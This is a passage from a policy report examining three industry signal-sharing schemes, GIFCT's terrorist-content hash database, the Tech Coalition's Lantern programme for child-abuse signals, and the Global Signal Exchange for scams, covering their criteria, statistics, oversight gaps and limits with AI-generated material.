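Real hashes are much longer, so accidental matches are far rarer, but platforms make a huge number of comparisons. Even if only one comparison in a billion produced a false match, a platform that checked every new picture against 330,000 entries would wrongly flag about one picture in 3,000. Because companies can set their own thresholds, the same entry can cause many more mistakes on one service than on another.

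### From Paris to Christchurch

Companies already used hashes to find images of child abuse, but in 2016 they hesitated to do the same for terrorism. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) recounts that executives worried about how to define terrorist speech. One expected governments to "come knocking" as soon as they heard about a central database. But after attacks in Paris and Brussels, European Union legislators threatened to regulate companies that did not act voluntarily. The companies announced the database before the end of 2016, and Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017.

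At first, members could add hashes only of images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which covered al-Qaeda and Islamic State. On 15 March 2019, a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GIFCT then widened the criteria to include attackers' footage of their own violence, and members said they had added more than 800 hashes related to the attack.

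GIFCT (2021) noted in a review of its criteria that the gunman's manifesto still did not qualify, and neither did the one posted before the 2019 shooting in El Paso, Texas. GIFCT later widened the rules again to cover attackers' manifestos.

### What members may add

GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) sets out three ways for a file to qualify. It can come from a terrorist organisation on the UN list. It can be the work of the perpetrator or an accomplice of an attack for which GIFCT has activated its incident response. Or it can pass four tests:

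- The producer is not a government body.
- The content carries a recognisable mark of a violent extremist group or ideology, such as a logo or slogan.
- Hatred of people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sex is central to the group's ideology.
- The content calls for violence.

Files admitted under these tests must also belong to a listed type, such as an attacker's manifesto or a publication with a group's branding. GIFCT also accepts hashes of web addresses flagged by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that alerts companies to terrorist material.

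These rules exclude nearly all the influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have described. Seventy fake newsrooms that praise or attack politicians for paying customers do not usually call for violence, and the test for government bodies excludes a state broadcaster's output.

### Who belongs and how much they have shared

According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), it had 39 members at the end of 2025 and its database held about 2.4 million hashes, including around 123,500 that members added that year. Anthropic joined in 2025. The AI developers Meta, Microsoft and Google (which owns YouTube) already belonged. OpenAI was not among the 13 companies that joined in 2024 and 2025.

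X, formerly Twitter, left GIFCT in 2025 to focus on its internal safety work. Only members have access to the hash database, so X can no longer check uploads against it.

Not every GIFCT member uses the database. At the end of 2024, GIFCT named 24 companies and services, out of 33 members, that had connected to it or were connecting. Most of the 24 host users' posts, videos or files.

The roughly 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024 represented about 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 texts from PDF documents. Each item has between five and six hashes on average, probably because companies use several types of hash and people circulate altered copies. New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* reports that members quickly found about 870 visually distinct images and videos related to a single shooting.

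Thorley had also counted about 200 texts in March 2023, when the database held 370,000 items, so the text collection had barely grown in almost two years. Anthropic's model Claude mainly writes text, so the database currently contains little that the company could compare Claude's outputs with.

### What happens after an attack

GIFCT's incident response lets members share information while an attack or its aftermath is still unfolding. Staff alert members to violence if attackers' footage of it could spread across their services. If the footage is circulating, GIFCT creates a label for the attack, and members upload hashes of each version they find. GIFCT also gives members background on the attack and the ideology behind it.

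GIFCT activated the response seven times in 2024. Four activations allowed members to add hashes: a school shooting in Perry, Iowa; a livestreamed event in Levittown, Pennsylvania; stabbings in Eskişehir, Turkey; and a killing and hostage-taking in Volgograd, Russia. The other three, for events in Mumbai, Moscow and Aleppo, involved alerts and information sharing without a new hash label.

There were 14 activations in seven countries in 2025. GIFCT revised the system during the year to make it more flexible, so the higher count does not mean that violence doubled. The current system has three types of activation, which GIFCT does not rank by seriousness. One type, the Perpetrator Content Incident, covers material that an attacker produced. GIFCT's *News & Updates* lists five of these between 18 September and 21 October 2026, after events in the Philippines, Italy, South Africa, Romania and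 Malaysia.

### The "content cartel" criticism

Douek, a legal scholar, uses the term "content cartel" for companies that jointly remove content or users without adequate oversight. She accepts that some threats require cooperation, since a group banned from one platform can move to another, but she objects that joint decisions are even harder to challenge than a single company's.

GIFCT was Douek's leading example. When she wrote in 2020, outsiders could not see what the database contained or who had added an entry, and no independent body had an established way to audit it. Outsiders could not tell whether the 800 Christchurch hashes included news reports that used short clips, or what share of the circulating versions the hashes covered. Douek also thought that technical words such as "hashing" made a contestable judgement about terrorism look neutral.

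Civil society groups raised similar concerns that year in a letter to GIFCT's director, published by CDT (2020), warning that officials on its advisory committee could bring about censorship outside the law. GIFCT's *FAQs* state that governments cannot access the database and that civil society holds a majority on the committee. The lack of access would stop an official from adding an entry directly, but not from informally pressing a member to add one. Companies created the database because of government pressure.

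GIFCT has become more open about the database as a whole. In 2022 its staff took over management from the member companies (GIFCT, 2022) and reviewed a sample of hashes for quality. GIFCT now publishes its criteria and the share of hashes under each label. At the end of 2024, about 91 per cent of hashes had a label for behaviour, and about three-quarters of those labels were for glorifying terrorist acts.

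Whether a film glorifies an attack or documents it can depend on who posts it and why, and a hash doesn't include that information. An outsider can see from aggregate statistics that "glorification" is the largest category, but not whether members applied the label correctly.

### How a mistake could spread

If one company mislabels a file, every member that trusts the label may remove it. Douek's examples of mistakes come from outside GIFCT, so they do not measure the error rate of its database. YouTube deleted more than 100,000 videos belonging to the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses. A French government unit told the Internet Archive to remove more than 500 web addresses as terrorist propaganda, including a collection of Grateful Dead recordings.

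GIFCT responds that each member makes its own decision, can dispute another member's label and must offer users a way to appeal. These safeguards work if employees look at the matched file, but they are much weaker if software removes every match, especially when the user has died, lost access to the account or never learns of the removal.

Members have rarely used the option to dispute labels. By the end of 2024, about 2 per cent of hashes had any feedback, and the vast majority of that feedback agreed with the label. The labels on the rest may be correct, or members may not have taken the time to respond.

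Old entries can also become impossible to check, because GIFCT never receives the original files and privacy laws require members to delete their copies after a certain period. GIFCT describes withdrawing the hash at that point as optional, so an entry could keep producing matches after the member that added it has deleted the file on which it based its decision.

### Pressure on small firms

Joint moderation can help small companies as well as put pressure on them. Douek describes JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland. Islamic State supporters had started to use the site, but its operator could not moderate Arabic and might have had to remove all Arabic content. Joining GIFCT gave him a more precise way to find propaganda, so the shared database probably protected speech on the site.

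A site owner has the right to overrule a larger company's label on an Arabic film, but if he cannot read Arabic, he may be unable to judge whether the label is correct. Refusing to join GIFCT is also risky, because politicians may treat membership as proof that a company takes terrorism seriously.

GIFCT offers members and applicants free advice on writing policies and publishing transparency reports. This makes joining easier, but it would not give JustPaste.it an Arabic-speaking moderator. Thorley also argued that the database had to remain usable for companies of every size, because perceptual hashes take more computing power than exact ones.

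Larger companies also have more say in how GIFCT works. For years, only its founders sat on its board. Members elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026, but Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold their seats without a vote.

### The START review

In 2024 GIFCT asked researchers from START, an American terrorism research centre, to lead a review of the database. The review's task, as described in GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups*, was to examine the criteria, find gaps and suggest expansions. START consulted member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations.

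START recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate. It also found obstacles that keep members from giving feedback on hashes. GIFCT said it would work on these obstacles, look for better measures of progress, and refine the criteria. It promised to implement recommendations throughout the year (GIFCT, 2025).

It is unclear whether the database has improved as promised. GIFCT's year-end review, *2025* (2025), describes the new incident response and an online portal for members under the heading of signal sharing, but it describes no change to the database's criteria or feedback system. The portal may help members learn to use the database. The most useful evidence of improvement would be a rise in the share of hashes that a second company has checked.

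### Why newly generated material escapes

A hash can only identify a file that resembles one somebody has already found. Hashes therefore work well for attack videos and magazines, which supporters copy and repost for years, but poorly for AI-generated content. If a user asks an image generator for a hundred propaganda posters, the first will not match anything in the database, and a hash of the first may not match the other 99. A company could loosen its matching threshold to catch more of them, but it would also flag more unrelated pictures.

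Text is even easier to vary. GIFCT uses a perceptual method for the text of PDFs, so it can recognise a manifesto even if someone changes a few sentences. But the method compares strings of characters rather than arguments, and a model can rewrite the whole manifesto in new words. A model can also produce different texts from a single prompt. ChatGPT wrote seven different tweets this way for the operation linked to Rybar.

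Hashes can still catch copies of AI-generated files. In 2024, GIFCT's research network published an article about AI-generated news broadcasts in Islamic State propaganda. Once a member has found and hashed such a broadcast, other members can recognise reposts of it. A version dubbed into another language might still match because the pictures are the same. An AI-generated song would be harder to catch. Thorley named audio as a gap in 2023, and the network has since reported on extremists' use of AI to make music.

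An AI developer could also check the files that users upload. If someone uploaded a still from the Christchurch video and asked an image editor to turn it into a poster, the developer could check the still against the database before generating anything. The poster might also match if it kept most of the original picture.

Developers of image generators could also contribute hashes. A developer that caught a user making branded propaganda could hash the pictures at once, which would let platforms automatically block them the first time the user tried to post them. The user could avoid the block by making another picture with a different company's model.

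The criteria don't easily cover fake footage of a real attack, because a sympathiser who generates it is neither the perpetrator nor an accomplice. The footage would have to qualify in another way. Participants in GIFCT's 2024 review of incident response were worried about a rise in AI-generated content around attacks.

### What 2.4 million hashes measure

The size of the database indicates how much material members have found, judged to meet the criteria and chosen to share, not how many people saw it. A video that a million people watch may need only one hash, but each version that supporters alter may need its own, even if nobody watches it.

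Hash counts could be a misleading measure of reach, as the labels for individual attacks show. About 13 per cent of hashes at the end of 2024 had such a label. Of these, 40 per cent (roughly 120,000) were for a killing in Udaipur, India, and 31 per cent (roughly 92,000) were for Christchurch. The Perry school shooting had about 30 hashes. These figures could reflect the number of altered copies, how hard companies searched, or how many types of hash they used, so the Udaipur video did not necessarily have a larger audience than the Christchurch one.

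GIFCT also reports that its members' services together have more than five billion monthly users. Any of these users might encounter terrorist material, but nearly all of them may never do so.

Thorley accepted that counting hashes was not enough to judge the database's value. GIFCT's statistics for 2024 cover hashes, distinct items, labels and feedback, but not matches, removals or views. Feedback is the closest of these to a report on outcomes, but it only shows other members whether a company agrees with an entry.

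Members could supply the missing figures. When a file matches a hash, a platform can tell whether its software blocked the upload or found the file later. If it found the file later, it can count the accounts that had already viewed it. GIFCT could add up these numbers for each attack, without identifying any user, and report how many views members had failed to prevent. That would be a better test of the incident response than the number of times staff activated it.

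## Lantern: sharing child-abuse signals with payment firms

The Tech Coalition is an alliance of 60 technology companies working together against the sexual exploitation of children online. In 2023 it launched Lantern, a programme for companies to share signals about offenders and abuse material. Lantern resembles GIFCT's database, but participating companies are also asked what they did with the signals they received. Lantern has included payment firms since August 2024.

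### How a signal moves through Lantern

Suppose a gaming company finds an adult pressing a child to move their conversation to a messaging app. The company bans the adult and, if he appears to have broken the law, reports him to the authorities. In the United States the report goes to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes it available to the police. The gaming company can then upload the adult's user name to Lantern. Investigators at the messaging firm look up the name, examine their own records and decide whether to ban the account.

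Lantern also accepts web addresses, hashes, keywords and prompts. Signals can include a user's name, date of birth, gender and contact details, according to the *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*. Before Lantern's launch, the Tech Coalition commissioned the assessment from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which advises companies on human rights.

Each signal must carry at least one tag from a shared list, such as "grooming" or "sextortion" (threatening to release someone's private images unless the person pays or meets other demands). The uploading company also states how severe the violation is and whether it has reviewed the case, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The tags help recipients decide what to investigate first. Lantern does not remove anything automatically, and a recipient may act only if it finds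 a violation of its own rules. GIFCT, by contrast, lets members delete every match without human review.

Joining Lantern is free, but companies must pass a vetting process. Each company must show that it has staff trained to investigate signals by hand and a privacy policy that tells users how it shares their information. Companies then sign a legal agreement with the other participants, and complete training and a compliance review every year. One of the 26 companies enrolled in 2024 could not meet the requirements and did not continue. Police forces, governments, charities and researchers cannot join.

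The signals are stored on ThreatExchange, a secure information-sharing system that Meta built and provides to Lantern free of charge. The Tech Coalition decides who has access. Investigators can search ThreatExchange by hand, and companies can connect their own software through an API, which lets programs exchange data automatically.

The Tech Coalition requires a manual review before a company uploads a signal, but it is unclear how much reviewers check when the signal is a web address. In 2024 most of the addresses had only a general tag for abuse material. The Tech Coalition suggested that companies may have copied them from advertisements or discussions without opening them. Moderators have good reasons not to open such links, but the recipient then has to find out what is on the page.

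### Three times as many signals, a third as many accounts

By the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 participants, three of them financial institutions. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* shows that participants shared more than three times as many signals that year as in 2024, but reported action against less than a third as many accounts.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses shared | 141,923 | 574,702 |
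| Hashes shared | 101,285 | 369,230 |
| Pieces of account information shared | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Keywords and AI prompts shared | 367 | 32,729 |
| **All signals shared** | **296,336** | **983,602** |
| Accounts acted on | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses acted on | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted on | 7,048 | 17,778 |
| Companies reporting outcomes | 10 | 21 or 26 |

The outcome figures exclude any action the uploading company had already taken on its own service. They are also minimums, because companies do not have to report outcomes. But voluntary reporting doesn't easily explain the fall, since more companies reported in 2025 than in 2024. A large company might have stopped reporting or changed how it counted, but the Tech Coalition does not publish figures for individual companies.

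The drop in account information is a more likely cause. These signals lead most directly to an offender's account, and companies shared 87 per cent fewer of them in 2025. In a 2024 trial, one company sent another the user names of people who kept opening new accounts to advertise abuse material, and the second company acted on 73.5 per cent of them. The Tech Coalition wants companies to share several signals about each offender to reverse the decline, but it does not report which types of signal led to the 31,504 account actions.

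Most of the growth came from web addresses and hashes, which made up 96 per cent of signals in 2025. An investigator can look up a user name by hand, but comparing hundreds of thousands of hashes with every file on a service requires automation. Only five companies used the API in 2025, while another 22 relied on the search page and four had not yet connected to ThreatExchange. The growth in 2025 went against the Tech Coalition's own 2024 conclusion that smaller, better uploads were preferable to bulk data.

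Some signals also arrived too late to act on. If a company has already banned an account when it receives the signal, the match adds nothing to the total. In one case, signals from Meta led Roblox and Discord to accounts they had not known about, but also matched accounts that both had already removed. Matches with removed accounts still confirm that a company's earlier decision was right, and the Tech Coalition planned to start recording them in 2026. It also planned to collect outcomes throughout the year and rely less on an annual survey.

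A single investigation can change a year's total considerably. During Lantern's pilot phase, the file-storage company MEGA shared web addresses it had removed for breaking its child-safety rules. Meta used them to start a wider investigation and removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, Pages and Instagram accounts (Meta, 2023). If one or two investigations of that size ended in 2024 and none in 2025, the total would have fallen even if Lantern worked equally well in both years.

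The Tech Coalition's figures are also inconsistent in places. Its 2025 report gives both 31,504 and 31,485 as the number of accounts acted on. The larger figure is probably the intended one, because it fits the total of 164,575 for all years. The Tech Coalition's *Expanding Lantern to the Financial Sector* lists 30,989 accounts up to the end of 2023, which are also included in that total.

The number of companies reporting outcomes is given as 26 on one page and 21 on another. The difference may be because some companies answered the annual survey but did not report regularly enough to meet the Tech Coalition's test of engagement. Neither discrepancy changes the comparison with 2024.

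### From a police request to 18 Cash App accounts

Lantern's best-documented case involving a payment firm began when police asked Meta for information. The police were investigating the production and distribution of child-abuse material, including original material that a man had shared. Meta found attempts to arrange meetings with children in exchange for money, goods or services. It also found signs of a network that included people with direct access to children.

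Meta reported the case to NCMEC and shared signals through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment app Cash App, used those signals to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. Block closed the accounts, banned the users and reported the activity to the authorities. Microsoft found several Xbox accounts linked to the same case and acted against them.

Block already held the payment records but had little reason to suspect these transactions. Block's *Scaling solutions for child safety online* (2026) explains that payment firms often cannot see the messages behind a transfer. OpenAI had the opposite problem in the Date Bait scam, where it lacked the payment records.

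Police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to an investigation that led to several arrests. It is less clear how much Lantern contributed. Meta was already helping the police and had reported the case to NCMEC, so the information might have reached investigators without Lantern. The Tech Coalition's press release *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026) credits all three companies' findings with contributing to the investigation, but the longer account in the Lantern report credits only what Meta shared.

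The 18 closed accounts are therefore better evidence of Lantern's effect than the arrests. The Tech Coalition did not publish how much money passed through the accounts or whether police arrested any of the account holders.

In a British case, Meta used signals from the livestreaming service Twitch to find the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be exploiting several boys. According to public sources, he was head coach at a children's football academy. Meta found that he also seemed to be using an Instagram account to pose as a teenage girl. It reported this to NCMEC, and British police later confirmed that they had arrested him. He was on bail and still under investigation when the Tech Coalition described the case. Twitch had already reported his activity to NCMEC, so police might have found him anyway, but Meta's report added evidence from two more accounts.

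### What the payment firms received

Block and Western Union were the first payment firms in the pilot that the Tech Coalition launched in August 2024. PayPal joined after Lantern participants noticed more PayPal account names in sextortion schemes aimed at children. Meta, Snap and MEGA supplied the signals.

The Tech Coalition gave the payment firms a separate database to keep them from searching Lantern's other signals. A technology company could add a signal to it only after confirming that the case had a financial element, such as a transaction. An extra legal agreement covered US financial regulations. The payment firms could receive signals but not send any back.

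Companies began sharing in the last quarter of 2024, and the pilot ran through the first half of 2025. According to the Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern*, 1,935 signals helped trigger 108 investigations, or about one for every 18 signals. A user name, an email address and a payment account may all belong to one suspect, so this ratio is not a success rate. By the end of the pilot, some signals had led to reports to the US government. The Tech Coalition published no totals for accounts closed, payments stopped or children identified, and offered the full results only to its members and Lantern participants.

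The Tech Coalition found early on that signals worked best when they included the date and amount of a confirmed transaction. A payment firm could then look for that payment even if the account name was wrong or had changed. But the firms did not always receive enough context to investigate.

The main testimony from a payment firm is a short statement by Tori Hill, a director at Western Union, in the Tech Coalition's 2025 report. Hill said that Lantern had helped the company identify suspicious activity potentially linked to child exploitation or sextortion, and that the sextortion leads were particularly useful because the company received "very few leads from law enforcement on this topic". This is good evidence that Lantern gave Western Union information it would otherwise have lacked. But Hill did not say how many payments the company had found, and the statement is not independent, because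 Western Union participates in Lantern and the report is the scheme's own.

Participants shared 1,215 signals about sextortion in 2025. Almost all came from social media companies, and many went to both technology and payment firms. If a social network bans an offender, they may open another account. A payment firm can also make the crime less profitable by closing the account that receives the money.

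The Tech Coalition made the arrangement permanent after the pilot. It initially accepted only US financial institutions, but later announced in *Lantern expands to financial institutions worldwide* that it was opening the programme to those in any country. It is giving priority to firms that handle payments between individuals.

Payment firms still cannot send signals through Lantern. Block can report that it closed 18 accounts, but it cannot use Lantern to give Meta the account names or the names of other people who paid them. Technology companies can send signals back. In a Brazilian case, MEGA disabled a link that Meta had shared, closed four accounts associated with it, then found related accounts and shared signals about them through Lantern. Block wants more ways to share signals with companies outside finance, though banking and privacy rules limit what it could send.

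### AI signals from companies that do not see the prompts

Participants shared 5,641 signals about AI-generated or AI-altered abuse material in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. All of them were web addresses shared by social media companies. The most common were links to "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude image.

The Tech Coalition warns that its counts reflect what companies chose to share, not how common a type of abuse is. The 17-fold increase therefore does not mean that abuse grew 17-fold. One undressing service may also use many web addresses, adding new ones as platforms block old ones. The links are still useful to companies that can act on the service itself. If the signal reached them, an app store could remove the app and a payment firm could refuse to process its sales.

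An AI developer could contribute different evidence, such as the prompts and uploaded photographs someone used to try to make abuse material, and the account behind them. Lantern accepts prompts, but the Tech Coalition counts them together with keywords. That category grew from 367 signals in 2024 to 32,729 in 2025. None of the 2025 signals in this category were counted as AI-related, which suggests that most were ordinary keywords, such as code words that offenders use.

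Several AI developers take part in Lantern. Google, Meta and Microsoft were among its 21 participants in August 2024, although each also runs other services that offenders use. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* lists OpenAI among the 35 current participants. A member of OpenAI's child-safety team sits on the Tech Coalition's board. Stability AI, which makes image generators, and the chipmaker NVIDIA joined the Tech Coalition in 2025, but companies have to apply to Lantern separately.

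For 2026, the Tech Coalition planned to recruit more companies that offer AI products and to start a working group for them within Lantern. The group would agree on how to share and use AI-related signals. Lantern already had similar groups for financially motivated abuse, grooming in games, and the hosting and distribution of abuse material.

AI companies have made more progress on reporting to the authorities. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* describes a template that they helped write for reporting AI-generated abuse material to NCMEC. It has fields for the prompt, the model's output and any sign that the material has spread to other platforms. Another template covers illegal images that developers produce while testing their own models for weaknesses. Developers can use it to make clear that there is no ordinary suspect or victim, so that police do not spend time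 looking for one. Companies could use the first template's fields for Lantern signals too, but they would have to decide how much of a prompt other companies need to see.

### Wrongful bans and lost access to money

BSR made 19 recommendations in its 2023 assessment of Lantern. It identified two main ways Lantern could harm users. Companies could share personal data improperly, or they could act on a signal wrongly, for example by closing an innocent person's account.

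Companies that took part in the early stages told BSR that signals often came without enough context to check them. For example, a company might receive a sexualised image of an older teenager without any evidence of the person's age. More context would help companies avoid mistakes but would also require sharing more personal data. Some companies' lawyers had advised against taking part because sharing users' data might conflict with the companies' own privacy policies.

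BSR also doubted that companies would always feel free to ignore a signal. Some countries require platforms to find and remove abuse material, so a company might act on every signal automatically to avoid being blamed for missing one. Smaller companies might also rely so heavily on Lantern that they neglect abuse specific to their own services.

The rules on manual review and tagging address some of these risks. The Tech Coalition also limits how long signals stay in the database, requires a second login step and has a policy of refusing government requests for data where it can. Three participants told the Tech Coalition in 2024 that they had received requests for information related to Lantern. BSR had also recommended technical barriers to bulk downloads. Such barriers will matter more if the Tech Coalition persuades more companies to use the API, because software can copy signals much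 faster than an investigator can.

Participants must let users appeal and must withdraw signals that no longer apply. But a Cash App customer who appeals to Block may be disputing Meta's judgement, possibly without knowing that Meta was involved. If Meta then withdrew the signal, Block would still have to decide whether to reopen the account.

Companies removed 44,210 signals from Lantern in 2025. After a removal, the Tech Coalition keeps only the signal's type and the removal date. This protects the people concerned, but nobody can then tell from the Tech Coalition's records how many signals were mistakes and how many had reached their time limit. The 2025 report includes no figures for appeals or restored accounts.

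Wrongful action by a payment firm can have wider effects than a social media ban. In a review of the financial pilot, BSR treated access to financial services as a human right because people need it to hold property and take part in economic life. It also examined the suspicious activity reports that financial institutions file with the US government. A mistaken signal could lead to a report on an innocent customer, even if the firm left the account open. Financial institutions are therefore asked on the application form how they will avoid acting against customers unnecessarily.

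The Tech Coalition published only summaries of this review and another that BSR carried out in 2025 on AI-related signals. BSR recommended that the Tech Coalition apply its existing rules consistently, keep its guidance on permitted signals up to date and continue to vet applicants carefully, including on how they handle appeals. Thirty of the 31 participants completed the annual compliance process in 2025, and the other joined too late in the year to take part.

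In the AI review, BSR noted that AI-generated abuse material made offenders more likely to be children themselves. A teenager who uses an undressing app on a classmate's photograph may have committed a serious offence, but sending their details to 30 companies could also cause lasting harm. In 2025 the Tech Coalition introduced stricter rules for signals about offenders under 18. Companies must take extra care to confirm that the information is well founded and necessary to share, and the Tech Coalition helps them send it only to the company directly concerned.

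## The Global Signal Exchange: a clearing house for scam signals

The Global Signal Exchange (GSE) collects scam signals in bulk. They mainly identify websites and servers, whereas Lantern's payment firms receive signals about individual suspects. Technology companies, security firms and government agencies add and use signals on the exchange, which held 1.2 billion by June 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to use it.

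### Who runs the exchange

Three organisations announced the exchange as a pilot in October 2024, and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *GASA, Google, and DNS Research Federation Join Forces* describes what each contributed. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a Dutch non-profit, brought its network of governments, companies and charities. The DNS Research Federation, a British non-profit, brought a data platform that already handled more than 43 million scam reports. Google brought money, AI tools and data. Storey and Zebarjadi (2024) report in *The new Global Signal Exchange will help fight scams and fraud* that Google's first contribution was a list of more than 100,000 web addresses of fraudulent merchants on Google Shopping, and that Google took in a million signals during the same test.

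The exchange formally opened in January 2025 as a British non-profit. The trade news site PPC Land reports that the exchange is owned by Oxford Information Labs (OXIL), a research organisation whose chief executive, Emily Taylor, also heads the exchange. The platform runs on Google's cloud. Google executives have called the exchange one of the most effective ways for industries to work together, but Google helped found and fund it, so their assessment is not independent.

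Any organisation with a legitimate interest in fighting scams, or the ability to act against them, can apply for accreditation. The exchange encourages members to contribute any lists of abusive sites they keep. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have joined, as have security firms such as Netcraft. Singapore's GovTech became the first government agency to join, in September 2025. GovTech and the Singapore police run a system that checks hundreds of thousands of websites a day, according to GovTech Singapore's *First government agency to join the GSE* (2025).

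### How a signal moves through the exchange

A signal is typically a web address, an IP address, or a report of a scam or phishing attack. Suppose the engineer in Leeds who lost £8,000 to a fake gold-trading club banks with a member of the exchange. After he complains, the bank adds the club's web address to the exchange and chooses which members may see it. The social network that ran the advertisement compares the address with the links in its other advertisements and finds three more advertisements from the same group. The company that registered the domain sees the address on its dashboard, checks the page and suspends the domain. Both companies can then report what they removed, or mark the signal as a mistake.

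The Global Signal Exchange (2025) calls itself a "meta aggregator" because it combines other organisations' data and does not look for scams itself. Members search the combined data through a tool called Compass, which also includes league tables based on the GSE Index. The index ranks domains, hosting companies and other infrastructure providers by how much they contribute to fraud.

Such rankings are hard to design. If one host has 1,000 scam sites among ten million customers and another has 500 among 5,000, a simple count puts the first host at the top. But one in ten of the second host's customers is a scammer, so an investigator would probably want to start there. In June 2026, the exchange adjusted how the index balances its factors.

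Web addresses are more useful as signals for some scams than for others. The job scam that OpenAI called Wrong Number began with text messages and continued on WhatsApp and Telegram, so phone numbers would have been more useful. In September 2026 the exchange partnered with XConnect, a telecoms data company, to combine its data with XConnect's phone-number intelligence, according to Somos' *XConnect and Global Signal Exchange Partner to Tackle Multi-Service Scams* (2026).

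### What 1.2 billion signals count

The exchange started with about 40 million signals. By July 2025 it had more than 320 million from 32 data providers, Identity Week reported, and by June 2026 it had 1.2 billion. PPC Land attributes the later growth to new members and new types of data. The total can grow without any increase in scams or in the number that members stop. For example, a security firm could add millions of signals in a day by connecting a list it has kept for years.

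Signals also vary widely in importance. A crew that registers 500 disposable domains can produce 500 signals even if nobody visits the sites. The Date Bait crew sent Indonesian men to only two dating sites, and by its own account took thousands of dollars a day from them.

OXIL's research arm has used the signals to study whom scammers target. In an analysis of 28.6 million signals published in March 2026, working-age adults ranked first among the targeted groups and older adults eleventh. The analysis counted signals rather than victims or losses, so this ranking does not necessarily contradict the FBI's particular concern for older people in the False Witness scam. Scammers can take a great deal of money from older people with only a few websites.

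GASA said at the launch that the exchange's ultimate goal was to halve online fraud within a decade. It will be difficult to tell whether that happens. GASA's 2024 report put the annual cost of scams at more than $1.03 trillion, while an accord that technology companies signed in 2026 cites GASA for a figure of $442 billion. The difference more likely comes from how researchers made the estimates than from losses falling by more than half.

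A survey that asks the same questions every year would be a better measure. In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global Scams Remain Widespread* (2026), 9 per cent of adults said they had lost money to a scam. If that share fell, the exchange would not necessarily be the cause, since banks, police and phone companies are also trying to stop scams.

### Why accuracy depends on feedback

Members could already report removals and false positives in 2025. On 26 June 2026 the exchange added a Feedback API, which lets a member's software send these reports automatically. People cannot do this work by hand at this scale. At one minute per signal, checking 1 per cent of 1.2 billion signals would take 200,000 hours.

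Feedback helps members decide which sources to trust. Imagine that one source sends 10,000 web addresses, of which 9,800 lead to scams, and another sends a million, of which 900,000 do. A company that blocked everything on both lists would block 200 legitimate addresses because of the first source and 100,000 because of the second. Members who only counted signals would miss this difference, and the second source would look a hundred times more valuable to them. With enough feedback, the company could block addresses from the first source automatically and check those from the second. The June update also added dashboards that show contributors how their own signals perform.

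A correct signal can become wrong. Criminals sometimes break into a small business's website and add a phishing page. If the owner removes the page but nobody updates the signal, other companies may keep blocking the site.

Automatic feedback could make signals look more reliable than they are. If a platform's software blocked every address it found in the exchange and reported each block as a removal, the signals would appear to have an excellent record even though nobody had looked at the pages. The exchange would therefore need to distinguish removals that followed an investigation from those that followed only the signal. It also needs members to respond, which GIFCT's members rarely do.

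*Global Signal Exchange hailed as fraud sharing model* (Tarre, 2026) quotes Lucien Taylor, the exchange's co-founder, as saying that reaching 1.2 billion signals was meaningful "only if partners can act on them". There is little published evidence that they do. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange* (2025) mentions a talk in which Raul Burgos of Meta said that early signals from Google had supported successful investigations, but it does not give the number of investigations or their results. The exchange does not appear to have published totals for removals or false positives.

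### The Vienna accord

On 16 March 2026, 11 companies signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud at a United Nations summit in Vienna. They were Adobe, Amazon, Google, Levi Strauss, LinkedIn, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest and Target (Courington, 2026, *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud*). A clothing company like Levi Strauss has a reason to take part because scammers often use well-known brands to sell goods that don't exist.

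The *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026) describes itself as a "voluntary set of principles and actions". It contains no targets, deadlines, reporting requirements or penalties, and leaves signatories to act in line with their own policies. Existing laws still apply to them, but the accord adds no duty that a regulator or customer could enforce.

| Subject | What the signatories agreed to | What the text leaves open |
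|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Collective efforts to share best practices and other information, as the law permits | Which signals to share, how often and with whom |
| Detecting scams | Processes to identify and address scams where "actionable signals are present" | How many scams a company should catch |
| Requests from police | A process for police and trusted government partners to report suspected scams | How quickly a company should respond |
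| Reports from users | Clear and accessible ways to report a scam | What a company should do with the report |

The accord signed by 11 technology companies names the Global Signal Exchange as one example of a sharing platform, alongside GASA and the Tech Against Scams Coalition, so a company could keep to the accord without sending the exchange any signals. The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* described a stronger commitment, reporting that the signatories would send signals to the exchange and use signals from it. Google separately said it would share more through the exchange in 2026.

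In places, the accord expects more of others than of its signatories. It calls for payment services to require more checks for a payment than for a message, although no bank signed it. There is a good argument for this, because a payment is often the last chance to stop a scam. But scammers find many of their victims on the signatories' own services. The accord also calls on governments to fund more police work, make data sharing easier, and create a safe harbour for companies that act against scams in good faith.

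Apple and TikTok did not sign, as The Next Web noted. Anthropic, X and Telegram are not on the list either. Telegram's absence is a serious gap because the crews behind Date Bait, Wrong Number and False Witness all sent people to the app.

TechRadar's *'People are facing sophisticated, global, organized criminal networks'* points out that the accord has no concrete targets or metrics. Outsiders therefore have no agreed way to judge whether it is working, and the signatories do not appear to have published any results. Meta announced in September 2026 that it had acted against 3.7 million scammers' accounts, but Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026) describes that work as a collaboration with the Singapore police, so it is not evidence that the accord changed anything.

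### Do AI developers use the exchange?

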